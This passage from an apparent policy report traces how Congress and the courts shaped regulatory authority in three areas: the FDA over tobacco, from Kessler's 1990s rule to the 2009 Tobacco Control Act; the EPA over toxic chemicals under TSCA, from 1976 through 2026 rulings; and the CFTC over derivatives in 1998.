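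Kessler called smoking a paediatric disease. The FDA had found that 82 percent of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they turned 18, so it expected that keeping cigarettes from teenagers would eventually reduce smoking at every age. The rule set no limit on nicotine and did not restrict sales to adults.

The legal theory had no such limits. If cigarettes were drug-delivery devices, they were so for smokers of every age, so the FDA was claiming authority over cigarettes sold to adults even though it chose not to use it. Gilhooley shows from the memoir that Kessler thought winning jurisdiction was "far more important than" any particular rule. He and his staff had discussed lowering nicotine levels over time to wean smokers off it, and in 1994 he told Congress that regulation might eventually remove nicotine-containing cigarettes from the market. The focus on children came partly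 from his view of the disease and partly from politics. President Clinton's consultant Dick Morris concluded from polls that only a rule about children was viable, and that one affecting adults might be "political suicide". Clinton then announced that companies still had a right to sell to adults.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued. In 1997 a federal judge in North Carolina upheld the FDA's jurisdiction and its limits on sales, but not its advertising restrictions. An appeals court then rejected the FDA's jurisdiction altogether, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, did not decide whether the companies "intended" nicotine's effects and ruled against the FDA on other grounds.

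The first was that jurisdiction would have required a ban. Under the 1938 act and its amendments, any drug or device must be safe for its intended use, and the FDA itself had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. A device that is dangerous when used as its label suggests is "misbranded", and nobody may ship a misbranded device across state lines. The agency also had to sort devices into three classes, and its findings would have required it to put cigarettes in class III. A class III device needs approval before sale, which requires reasonable assurance that it is safe. Either rule would have forced cigarettes off the market, but Congress had passed six laws on smoking and health since 1965, all of which assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale.

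The FDA had anticipated this problem and argued that a ban would be dangerous, because millions of addicted people would go through withdrawal and many would turn to a black market. It therefore considered cigarettes "safe" in the relevant sense, compared with a ban. O'Connor called this implausible, because the statute's test is whether a product's benefits to its user outweigh its risks, as they can with a toxic cancer drug, and nobody claimed that for cigarettes. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that under the section on banned devices the agency "may" start proceedings but doesn't have to. He also noted that the majority's argument could equally prove that the FDA had jurisdiction and had to ban cigarettes.

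O'Connor's second ground was the history of the tobacco laws. When the Federal Trade Commission tried to require health warnings in 1964, Congress responded with a 1965 law that prescribed one mild warning for cigarette packs and prohibited any other. In the 1970s a court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had authority over cigarettes under a hazardous-substances law, and Congress removed that authority before the commission could use it. FDA officials, meanwhile, kept telling Congress that they had no jurisdiction. O'Connor concluded that Congress had legislated on that understanding and so had "effectively ratified" it. She said she was relying only on the laws Congress had passed, not on the many bills it had rejected that would have given the FDA authority.

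Breyer thought those laws could just as easily be read as leaving the FDA's authority unchanged. A 1997 statute even provided that it should not be read to affect the question either way.

### The major questions doctrine

In a short third part of the opinion, O'Connor wrote that this was "hardly an ordinary case". At the time, courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but she doubted that Congress would have given an agency a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion".

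Later courts built a doctrine on that passage. In 2014 the Supreme Court cited it in refusing to let the Environmental Protection Agency extend a permit programme to millions of small sources of greenhouse gases. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a majority used the name "major questions doctrine" for the first time, rejecting a plan that relied on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. An agency that claims power of vast economic or political significance, as Kessler did, must now point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court is most suspicious when an agency discovers the power in an old statute after years of not using it, and when Congress has considered granting the same power and declined, both of which were true of Kessler's claim.

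The rule is tougher now than in 2000. O'Connor used the size of the power the FDA claimed to support a reading of the statute that she already thought was plain. Since 2022, the lack of a clear grant of authority has been able to decide a case by itself. Gilhooley, writing twenty years earlier, found it sensible to demand more evidence of delegation for bigger decisions, but complained that the majority had given little guidance on how to do so. She also worried that a strict version would stop agencies from adapting old laws to new problems. Breyer had argued nearly the opposite of the majority. He thought a decision as visible as regulating tobacco was safer to leave to an agency, because voters would hold the president responsible for it.

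A modest first rule offers little protection to an agency that stretches an old statute. Judges ask what else the agency could do if its reading were correct, and in this case the FDA's lawyers had told the Court that the agency could ban cigarettes if it found no reasonable assurance of safety.

### Would a narrower claim have survived?

Gilhooley blames the defeat on Kessler, who "sought too much". In her view, his open-ended claim let the companies turn a case about selling cigarettes to children into one about banning cigarettes for everybody. She argues that the FDA should have claimed authority over youth smoking only and renounced any power to ban sales to adults. It could then have proved intent partly from advertising aimed at teenagers, such as the Joe Camel cartoons, and would not have needed the awkward argument about black markets. She also objects to the broad claim on democratic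 grounds, because once the courts had accepted it in an easy case, a later administration could have moved on to adult smoking with little public debate.

If she is right, this is a striking case for narrow authority, because the agency lost all its claimed authority over tobacco by refusing to give up power it was not using. The opinion gives her some support, since O'Connor mentioned "the breadth of the authority that the FDA has asserted". The vote was also five to four, so the agency needed to persuade only one more justice.

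Most of the majority's reasoning, though, would also have applied to the narrower claim. Once a cigarette counted as a device, the statute required a ban, and an agency cannot cancel a statutory duty by promising not to carry it out. A cigarette is dangerous when used as directed, whether the smoker is 16 or 60. The FDA could have replied that the later tobacco laws had removed that duty for adults and left it in place for minors. But the majority's second ground was that those laws excluded the agency altogether.

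Gilhooley's case is weakest on the tobacco laws. She acknowledges in a footnote that the Court treated them as a separate reason for its decision, and says she does not examine that reason separately. O'Connor wrote that Congress's scheme "precludes any role for the FDA", which would rule out even a role limited to teenagers. Since 1992, one of the six laws had put states at risk of losing certain federal grants unless they prohibited the sale of tobacco to anyone under 18. Congress had therefore already chosen to deal with youth smoking through the states. On Breyer's reading of the same history, the FDA would have won with either the narrower claim or the broader one.

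A youth-only claim would probably have lost before the same five justices. It could have won only if one of them had objected mainly to the scale of the FDA's claim, and none wrote separately to say so. The advertising limits were vulnerable in any case. Massachusetts had modelled a ban on tobacco billboards near schools on the FDA's, and the Supreme Court struck it down on free-speech grounds in 2001.

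### Philip Morris changes sides

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought the FDA up to the Supreme Court, but some of its staff were already preparing to lose. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study of documents released in lawsuits, describes a 1999 presentation on possible regulation around the world. The presentation suggested that where the science of less harmful products was unsettled, it would be "desirable to work with regulators". In late February 2000, about three weeks before the Court ruled in its favour, the company said publicly that it was open to some regulation. By March 2001 it was asking Congress to give the FDA "meaningful, tough and effective regulatory authority".

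Philip Morris asked for regulation by the FDA, which it had just defeated, mostly because of what would happen without a law. In 1997 the industry had offered to accept much of the FDA's rule as part of a national settlement that would also have given it some immunity from lawsuits. The deal needed Congress's approval. Kessler urged Congress to reject it because of the immunity and because it would have restricted the FDA's authority, and Congress never enacted it. The companies settled with the states instead. According to Weiss (2024), in *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy*, they had paid the states nearly $160 billion by 2023, and they also gave up cartoons, outdoor advertising and branded merchandise. Philip Morris cited the settlement as a reason for changing its mind.

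Gilhooley adds two possible motives. Philip Morris was developing a smokeless cigarette whose legal status was uncertain, and complying with federal rules might help it in court when smokers sued. Barker, in *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), reports that the company would not support a bill without limits on damages under state tort law. When a draft bill in 2000 left out that protection, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill that bill and any other like it. The company also refused to accept a ban or any cut in nicotine so deep that adults would no longer want to smoke.

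Rival companies said that Philip Morris was seeking a competitive advantage, and one of their lobbyists called its positions "nuts". Their suspicion was reasonable, because a dominant company has less to fear from restrictions on advertising and new products than one trying to catch up. Some health campaigners also doubted Philip Morris's sincerity. But the company lobbied for years, helping to write bills and showing Republicans polls in which suburban swing voters favoured FDA regulation. It publicly criticised two early bills while privately gathering support for them, to avoid appearing to dictate terms.

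### The bargain of 2009

A version of the bill failed in 2004. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* warned at the time that the public might take "FDA regulation" to mean the strong powers the agency has over medicines, when its powers over tobacco would have been weaker. Another version passed the House in 2008, but President George W. Bush's advisers threatened a veto and the Senate did not vote on it. Bush's FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, had warned that the agency had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products and that the law might make people think cigarettes were safe.

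Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, with a vote of 307 to 97 in the House and 79 votes in favor in the Senate. President Obama signed it that month. Its supporters included the main health groups and Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris (Berman 2018, *The Faltering Promise of FDA Tobacco Regulation*). The table lists the main powers and their limits.

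| Subject | What the FDA gained | What Congress withheld or exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of cigarettes | Power to set standards, including lower nicotine | No ban on cigarettes and no cut in nicotine to zero |
| Flavours | A ban on flavoured cigarettes, written into the Act | Menthol exempt, though the FDA may restrict it later |
| New products | Review before sale | Products on sale by 15 February 2007 exempt |
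| Sales and advertising | Power to restrict both | Only as far as free-speech law allows |
| Age of purchase | A national minimum of 18 | No power to raise it |
| Other tobacco products | Power to extend the Act to them by rule | Not covered at first |

The Act also required the FDA to reissue most of its 1996 rule. Philip Morris gave way on lawsuits, and the Act left state product liability law alone. By rejecting the 1997 settlement, opponents of immunity eventually got an FDA law that did not grant it, but the agency went twelve more years without general authority over cigarettes.

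Narrowing the bill was clearly part of the bargain. Altria would not have supported a law that allowed a ban, and the menthol exemption protected a large part of the market. But these concessions had been on offer for years. Shortly before the Act passed, Barker noted that the bills that had gained momentum since 2001 were identical or very similar. The main change between the failure of 2008 and the success of 2009 was the election, which replaced a president whose advisers had threatened a veto with one who supported the bill. The concessions may have been necessary, but they were not enough to pass the bill while the president opposed it.

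The Act covers a single industry, as supporters of a narrow mandate would recommend, and gives the FDA one of the strongest regulatory powers, review before sale. But Congress did not simply trade breadth for strength, because the main concessions limited what the FDA could do about cigarettes, the most dangerous product. A new device that may be less harmful than a cigarette must get through an expensive review, while a cigarette sold in early 2007 can stay on the market without one.

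Glantz and colleagues (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, found further weaknesses in the procedures. The FDA must consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it might create demand for contraband, and each requirement gives companies grounds to litigate for years. The Act also overrides state and local rules on what tobacco products may contain. But states kept their power over sales, which Massachusetts and California have since used to ban the sale of menthol cigarettes.

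### What the FDA has done with its authority

Congress told the FDA's new scientific committee on tobacco to study menthol first. Menthol makes smoke less harsh, which makes it easier for young people to start. In March 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health and estimated that a ban would save more than 300,000 lives by 2050. Two tobacco companies sued over members who had testified against the industry or advised drug companies. The FDA removed those members, although it eventually won the case. The FDA's own review of the science also found that menthol probably increased both smoking among young people and addiction, but no ban followed.

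Berman found that the FDA issued no product standards under President Obama. Courts struck down both the Act's limits on colour and images in advertising and the agency's first set of graphic warning labels. Smoking continued to decline slowly, as it had before 2009, with no change that he could attribute to the Act.

The agency tried again in April 2022, when it formally proposed a menthol ban. The Biden White House delayed the final rule until Biden left office, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The FDA also announced a plan to lower nicotine in 2017 but did not propose a limit until January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The proposal would cap nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive. The Act permits this cap because it is above zero, but companies have to comply only if the agency makes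 the rule final.

E-cigarettes took up much of the agency's attention instead. They were a minor product when Congress wrote the Act, and the FDA did not extend its authority to them until 2016. Berman reports that in 2018, 27.1 percent of high-school students had used a tobacco product, including e-cigarettes, in the past month, the highest share since 2002. Some makers then switched to laboratory-made nicotine, which fell outside the legal definition of a tobacco product, so Congress amended the law in 2022 to cover it. In 2019, Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, which it had forbidden the FDA to do.

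Every e-cigarette needs the FDA's authorisation, and for years the agency granted few. Weiss counted 23 in 2024. By August 2026 the total was 48, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Three Juul2 Products* (2026). The latest included a menthol pod from Juul. The FDA found that 28 to 49 percent of smokers who used it had stopped smoking completely after six weeks, against 20 to 35 percent with the tobacco-flavoured version. It decided that this benefit outweighed the pod's appeal to young people. The agency has refused other menthol products, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld two of those refusals, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Backs FDA's Block On Vape Marketing*.

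Far more products are on sale than the FDA has authorised. In May 2026 the agency announced that it would generally give low priority to acting against unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches if it had accepted and filed an application for them under its current rules. Applications for flavoured e-cigarettes must also contain enough data to judge their effect on public health, and all the unauthorised products remain illegal (National Law Review, *FDA's New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance*, 2026). *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported that current and former officials thought the looser approach could release hundreds more products. Speaking for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Richardson called it a gift to the industry and objected that the agency had not asked for public comment (*New FDA Guidance Gives the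 Tobacco Industry a Free Pass*, 2026).

Enforcement has been limited even against products that do not qualify. Ortega's *The FDA's evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation* (2026) counted 65 warning letters in the first months of 2026, against more than 200 by the same point in 2025, although Congress had directed $200 million in industry fees to enforcement against e-cigarettes. By contrast, Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) blames a huge backlog of applications, which has made the agency routinely miss its legal deadline. On 28 September 2026, the FDA (2026) said it was considering changes to the application process, which companies are challenging in a Texas court.

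### Capture or a public health gain

Barker saw the bill that became the Act as the latest case of a big company capturing regulation. He compared it with the railroads, which resisted federal regulation in the nineteenth century until they decided it was inevitable, then worked to shape it. He argued that Philip Morris would gain respectability and an advantage over its competitors, while an already overloaded FDA would seem to vouch for cigarettes. One health researcher suggested renaming the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". Barker advised Congress to wait until it could pass a law without heavy industry influence.

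Supporters of the Act thought even a compromised law would be much better than none. Kessler, who had lost the earlier fight, endorsed it. The Act gave the FDA power over ingredients, new products and health claims, and it revived most of the youth rule. Teenage cigarette smoking has since fallen to very low levels. It is hard to say how much of that decline is due to the Act, because taxes, the higher purchase age and e-cigarettes all affected teenagers in the same years. Berman judged in 2018 that the industry had predicted the law's effects better than the health groups had.

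Weiss also says the agency is captured, but by anti-smoking groups, which he accuses of turning it against e-cigarettes that could help smokers quit. He is not a neutral source, since he spent most of the preceding decade as a lawyer and executive at the e-cigarette company NJOY. His theory overlaps with Barker's, because a slow and costly review of new products suits both campaigners who distrust e-cigarettes and companies that sell cigarettes. Weiss cites the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", who both want the law to close liquor stores on Sundays, for different reasons.

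The history of menthol fits neither theory well. The FDA proposed to ban menthol cigarettes, a large share of those sold in America, which an agency controlled by the industry would be unlikely to do. But it made the proposal eleven years after its own committee's report, and an agency controlled by the campaigners would not have waited that long.

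## The EPA and toxic chemicals, 1976 to today

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over almost every industrial chemical in the United States, but its terms made it very hard for the agency to restrict any of them. The tobacco law of 2009, by contrast, gave a regulator strong powers over one industry.

### Many chemicals and little power

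The Act covered the chemicals in solvents, plastics, paints, insulation and brake linings. Congress mainly excluded products that other laws already covered, such as pesticides, medicines and food. The EPA could order a warning label, limit how much of a chemical companies made, or ban the chemical. The agency could act at any stage from manufacture to disposal.

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA compiled its first inventory, and companies could keep selling them without showing that they were safe. A company with a new chemical had to notify the agency 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Until 1962, drug law also let companies sell a new drug if the regulator did nothing, but they had to submit safety tests. Before the EPA could order tests on a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical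 might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without tests.

To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk", a judgment that included the chemical's benefits and the cost of doing without it. The agency then had to choose the "least burdensome requirements" that would give adequate protection. Companies could cross-examine its witnesses on disputed facts. Congress also told judges to strike down any restriction that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than they apply to most regulations. These clauses illustrate the weakness by design that Terry Moe described.

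### The asbestos ban in court

The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel it had appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it issued a rule phasing out most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. It put the cost at about $450 million to $800 million, which is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

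Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban because the EPA had not met the Act's burden of proof. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic and upheld the EPA's decision to use the Act against a danger spread across many industries, so the agency kept its broad mandate.

The judges read "least burdensome" to mean that the EPA had to consider its options in order, from mild ones such as labels up to a total ban, and work out the costs and benefits of each. It could ban a product only after showing that the milder options would leave too much risk. But the EPA had compared only a ban and no further regulation, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had not calculated the effect of intermediate limits because it believed that no exposure was free of risk.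 The judges replied that Congress had not asked it to reduce risk to zero.

They also criticised its calculations:

- The EPA counted only the lives saved by the year 2000, although many asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and then used the uncounted lives to justify high costs. Its ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives in that period at $43 million to $76 million each.
- It banned some products that had no substitute, on the theory that the ban would lead someone to invent one.
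- It declined to assess the dangers of likely substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens.
- For some products, most of its case rested on exposure estimates borrowed from similar products, and it told the public about this method only after the hearings had ended.

The EPA could have fixed much of this with better work. It is reasonable to expect a regulator to check whether the replacement for a carcinogen also causes cancer. The requirement to rule out every less burdensome option was a more lasting problem, because it applied to every future ban. Since the EPA had to justify a ban separately for each use of a chemical, its broad mandate added to its burden of proof.

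The court sent the rule back to the EPA, which was free to try again but gave up, having spent ten years on one of the best-understood poisons in industry. The EPA later asked the court which parts of the ban still stood. According to a clarification published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the ban still covered new uses of asbestos and products that companies had already stopped making. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter, and that after 1991 the agency did not try to use it to prohibit a chemical. That remained true until Congress rewrote the law. By the usual count, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in the Act's first forty years. One was asbestos, and another was PCBs, a group of industrial coolants and insulators that Congress had ordered it to phase out.

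### Why the chemical industry wanted a new law

Chemical companies had won in court, but states could still regulate them. According to J. J. Keller's *Preemption of state requirements and exemptions to preemption*, the 1976 Act displaced state rules only for specific chemicals, essentially those on which the EPA had acted. Since the EPA acted on very few, the states were almost entirely free, and they began to restrict flame retardants, bisphenol A in baby bottles and other chemicals. Large retailers drew up lists of ingredients they would not stock, and the European Union passed a much stricter law in 2006. By about 2009 the industry's main trade group, the American Chemistry Council, was asking Congress to modernise the Act. This is the defensive preemption that DeShazo and Freeman described, although here the industry had helped to produce the state laws by weakening the federal regulator.

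In May 2013, shortly before he died, Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey, who had sponsored reform bills for years, introduced the first bipartisan one with David Vitter of Louisiana. No disaster prompted this bill. A chemical spill in West Virginia left about 300,000 people without safe tap water and drew attention to the old law's failings, but it happened about eight months later, in January 2014.

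Congress argued mostly about preemption, or how far the federal law should displace state regulation of chemicals. Denison (2015), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, which backed the reform, called preemption "by far the most difficult and contentious" part of the debate. Some companies wanted the law to displace all state regulation of chemicals on the day it passed. Senator Barbara Boxer of California wanted no preemption, and several state attorneys general and many health groups sided with her. She accepted the final bill after its sponsors cut back the preemption.

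The House passed the final text by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016, the Senate passed it by voice vote in June, and President Obama signed it on 22 June. It was the first major reform of the Act in forty years, as the American Chemistry Council's *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019) notes. That paper gives the House vote as 398 to 1, which was the vote on an earlier version in 2015.

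### What the EPA gained

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act kept the old law's wide coverage and removed several obstacles to using it. The EPA must now evaluate the safety of chemicals already on the market, starting with those most likely to cause harm. It must decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and must take account of people who are especially vulnerable or heavily exposed. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule that removes that risk. It considers costs only when choosing among restrictions, and the law no longer requires it to choose the "least burdensome" one.

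A new chemical can no longer go on sale by default if the EPA misses its deadline. The agency can order tests more easily and has enforceable deadlines, and for ten years it could charge manufacturers fees to help pay for the work. But Congress left the "substantial evidence" test in place.

None of this required the EPA to accept authority over fewer chemicals. The industry instead got limits on the states' authority, and federal AI bills now offer developers a similar exchange.

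### When a state may still act

Under the 2016 law, federal action displaces state restrictions one chemical at a time. The Environmental Defense Fund's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) stresses that a state loses authority only over a chemical on which the EPA is acting. What the state may still do about that chemical depends on how far the EPA has got with it.

| Stage of the EPA's work on a high-priority chemical | What a state may do |
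|---|---|
| The EPA has not yet published the scope of its risk evaluation | Pass new restrictions |
| The EPA has published the scope and is evaluating the chemical | Enforce existing restrictions but add none |
| The EPA has found an unreasonable risk but has no final rule | Pass new restrictions, which the final rule may displace |
| The EPA has issued a final rule | Neither add nor enforce restrictions on the risks and uses the rule covers |
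| The EPA has formally found no unreasonable risk | Neither add nor enforce restrictions on the risks and uses it evaluated |

The second row describes pause preemption, which ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or when the deadline passes, whichever comes first, so a slow agency cannot hold the states back indefinitely. An evaluation should take at most three and a half years, so the pause should last about three at most. The Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question* (2025) notes that the pause never applied to the first ten chemicals the EPA reviewed or to evaluations that a manufacturer requests.

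The last two rows show permanent ceiling preemption, which applies even where the EPA decided that no restriction was necessary. However, the U.S. Code (2020) limits this preemption to the hazards, exposures, risks and uses included in the EPA's final action. If the EPA evaluates a solvent only as a paint stripper, a state can still restrict it as a degreaser.

Congress also let states keep every restriction they had adopted before 22 April 2016 and keep taking new action under laws in force on 31 August 2003. The second exemption protects California's Proposition 65, a 1986 measure that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States may enforce rules identical to federal ones, regulate chemicals under their air, water or waste laws, and require companies to report information. They can apply to the EPA for a waiver from either kind of preemption. Victims can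 still sue under state law.

Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2026) concludes that the law took too much authority from the states but left them able to lead on many chemicals, perhaps most. Toxic-Free Future campaigns for stricter chemical rules, so this is a fairly favourable verdict from a likely critic. The industry gained uniform rules across states only where the EPA had finished its work, which gave companies some reason to want a working EPA.

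### Ten years of the new powers

In 2024 the EPA restricted five well-known chemicals, as many as in the Act's first forty years. They were asbestos, the paint stripper methylene chloride, and the industrial chemicals trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. The asbestos rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type companies still imported, in stages, with some protections for workers in the meantime.

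The agency has fallen far behind on the rest. By the middle of 2026 it owed proposed rules for fourteen chemicals and was under a court order to finish ten evaluations by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Its reviews of new chemicals are also late. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing at which Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council testified that more than 80 percent of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline. John Carey of the fragrance company dsm-firmenich said that notices of new chemicals had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025 and blamed the law for driving innovation abroad. Tracey Woodruff, a public health researcher, replied that the EPA had still approved the overwhelming majority. Both could be right, because long reviews can deter companies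 even if nearly all of them end in approval.

On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit vacated one of the five restrictions, the methylene chloride rule, which had banned 40 uses and imposed workplace limits on 13 more. According to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026), this was the first time a federal court had interpreted the substance of the 2016 provisions on existing chemicals. The judges held that the EPA had to judge each use separately and could not declare a whole chemical unreasonably risky and then regulate every use of it. They also faulted the agency for ignoring studies that found no significant harm and for discounting the protective equipment that many workers wear, as Chemical Processing's *EPA's Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* reports. The rule's exposure limits were about ten times stricter than those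 of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

The American Chemistry Council welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the Act is "not a zero-risk statute", a phrase the same court had used in 1991. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026), by lawyers who specialise in chemicals, calls the ruling the most influential precedent under the Act since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. The comparison is partly fair. The EPA no longer has to work through milder options first, but it must prove its case for each use, with existing safeguards counted against that case, and this is a heavy burden for a chemical with 53 uses.

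Two months later, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the same court dismissed every challenge to the asbestos rule for lack of standing. Trade associations had argued that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups had argued that it did not go far enough, but none had properly shown that the rule injured its members. The trade associations had addressed the point in a couple of sentences, without identifying an affected member. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The ban does not cover asbestos already in older buildings. Since the judges never considered whether the ban was lawful, its survival is weak evidence that the 2016 law fixed the problem of 1991.

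### Attempts to narrow the Act

The EPA is now narrowing its approach. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, give more weight to protective equipment, and choose which uses and exposures to evaluate. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 4 November 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For November 2026* (2026). It is also reconsidering its trichloroethylene rule and has proposed postponing several of that rule's bans by about a year, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule* (2026).

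Judging each use of a chemical separately could also reduce both what the EPA regulates and what the states are allowed to regulate. An agency that gives one verdict per chemical will rarely find a widely used solvent safe, but one that judges fifty uses separately will probably clear some of them. Each formal finding of no unreasonable risk preempts state restrictions on that use.

House Republicans released a draft bill on 15 January 2026. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), its main changes would limit the EPA to considering risks that were "more likely than not" to occur, restrict its review of a new chemical to the uses the manufacturer had named, and let it exempt chemicals approved in certain other countries. Current law requires the agency to remove an unreasonable risk, but the draft would often require it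 only to minimise the risk "to the extent reasonably feasible", according to The New Lede's *House Republicans move to roll back key protections in US chemical safety law*. The draft also included an exemption for certified fire-suppression chemicals used in aerospace.

The American Chemistry Council supported the draft, and Democrats attacked it. The New Lede's *Hearing underscores partisan rift over GOP proposal to loosen chemical safety rules* reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey complained at the hearing that chemical safety had "always been a bipartisan effort". The Senate held its own hearing on a draft, and 250 organisations wrote to the responsible committee in July to oppose weakening the law. With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments.

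Congress had to decide whether to renew the EPA's authority to charge fees, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. SOCMA (2026), a trade group for chemical manufacturers, called the renewal a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" and urged Congress not to extend the fees without changing the law. Congress extended them only until 11 December, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. The expiry date gives the industry a chance to renegotiate the bargain of 2016, but letting the fees lapse would hurt companies too, since the fees help pay for the reviews they want the EPA to speed up.

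## Financial regulators before and after the 2008 crisis

No disaster prompted the chemicals law of 2016. In finance, Congress cut the authority of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) two years after a serious warning, then expanded it two years after the 2008 crisis. Congress had created the agency in 1974 to oversee futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 1998 the CFTC, then led by Brooksley Born, asked whether its rules for privately traded derivatives still made sense. By the end of 2000 Congress had removed most of its authority over them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the agency more power over that market than it had ever had.

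### The questions of 1998

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. The typical private derivative is a swap. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one, which protects it if rates rise. Traders measure the market by notional value, the sum on which the payments are calculated. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, this was $69.9 trillion worldwide in June 1998. Notional value greatly overstates what anyone stands to lose, and the contracts' market value was only about 3 percent of it.

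The law required futures to trade on exchanges that the CFTC supervised. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a study for Congress, finds that on a plain reading this requirement also covered swaps, but the agency had not enforced it against them. In 1993 the CFTC formally exempted swaps between large, sophisticated parties, if they negotiated each contract individually and no clearing house guaranteed it. (A clearing house takes over both sides of a trade, so that neither party loses if the other goes bankrupt.) The agency kept its power to prosecute fraud and manipulation. Over the next few years, several users of derivatives lost large sums, including Orange County, California, which went bankrupt.

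The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, a document agencies use to collect opinions before proposing rules. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades, and whether some restrictions should be loosened. The release changed no rules, and the CFTC promised that any new restrictions would not apply to existing contracts. It expected to defer to other regulators where their standards were already adequate.

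The opposition began before the release came out. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes handwritten notes from an April 1998 meeting of financial regulators. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the "financial community" was "petrified" and warned that the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction. Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan worried that the market would move to London. On 7 May, the day of the release, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced their "grave concerns" in a U.S. Treasury (1998) statement. At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker said that numerous industry representatives, including most agricultural interests, had also asked the CFTC to hold off.

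Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, made the legal argument in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The CFTC could exempt most futures from the requirement to trade on an exchange, but not futures on individual company shares. If swaps were futures, a swap based on shares would be illegal, and the losing party might refuse to pay. The release did not call swaps futures, but the agency could regulate them only if they were. Summers thought the market had grown for ten years because regulators had left that question unanswered. He also reported anecdotes of dealers moving business abroad.

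In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) replied that nobody had produced evidence of any disruption. She pointed out that the same group of regulators had told Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could always tighten its exemptions. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, was also unconvinced. She wrote in an internal email that, by the Treasury's argument, the government could never discuss regulating any market.

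Born had the better case on jurisdiction, since Jickling considers swaps "clearly" in the character of futures. But the same reading supported Summers's worry, because the stronger the CFTC's claim to swaps, the more existing contracts might be void.

### The moratorium and the Act of 2000

In June 1998 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC proposed a bill to stop the CFTC from writing new rules on swaps while regulators studied the market. Born objected that the bill would limit her agency's ability to respond in an emergency and might block fraud cases, while the SEC and the bank regulators could keep writing their own rules. Officials from the three agencies had already told a House committee that their agencies should divide the CFTC's authority over the market among themselves.

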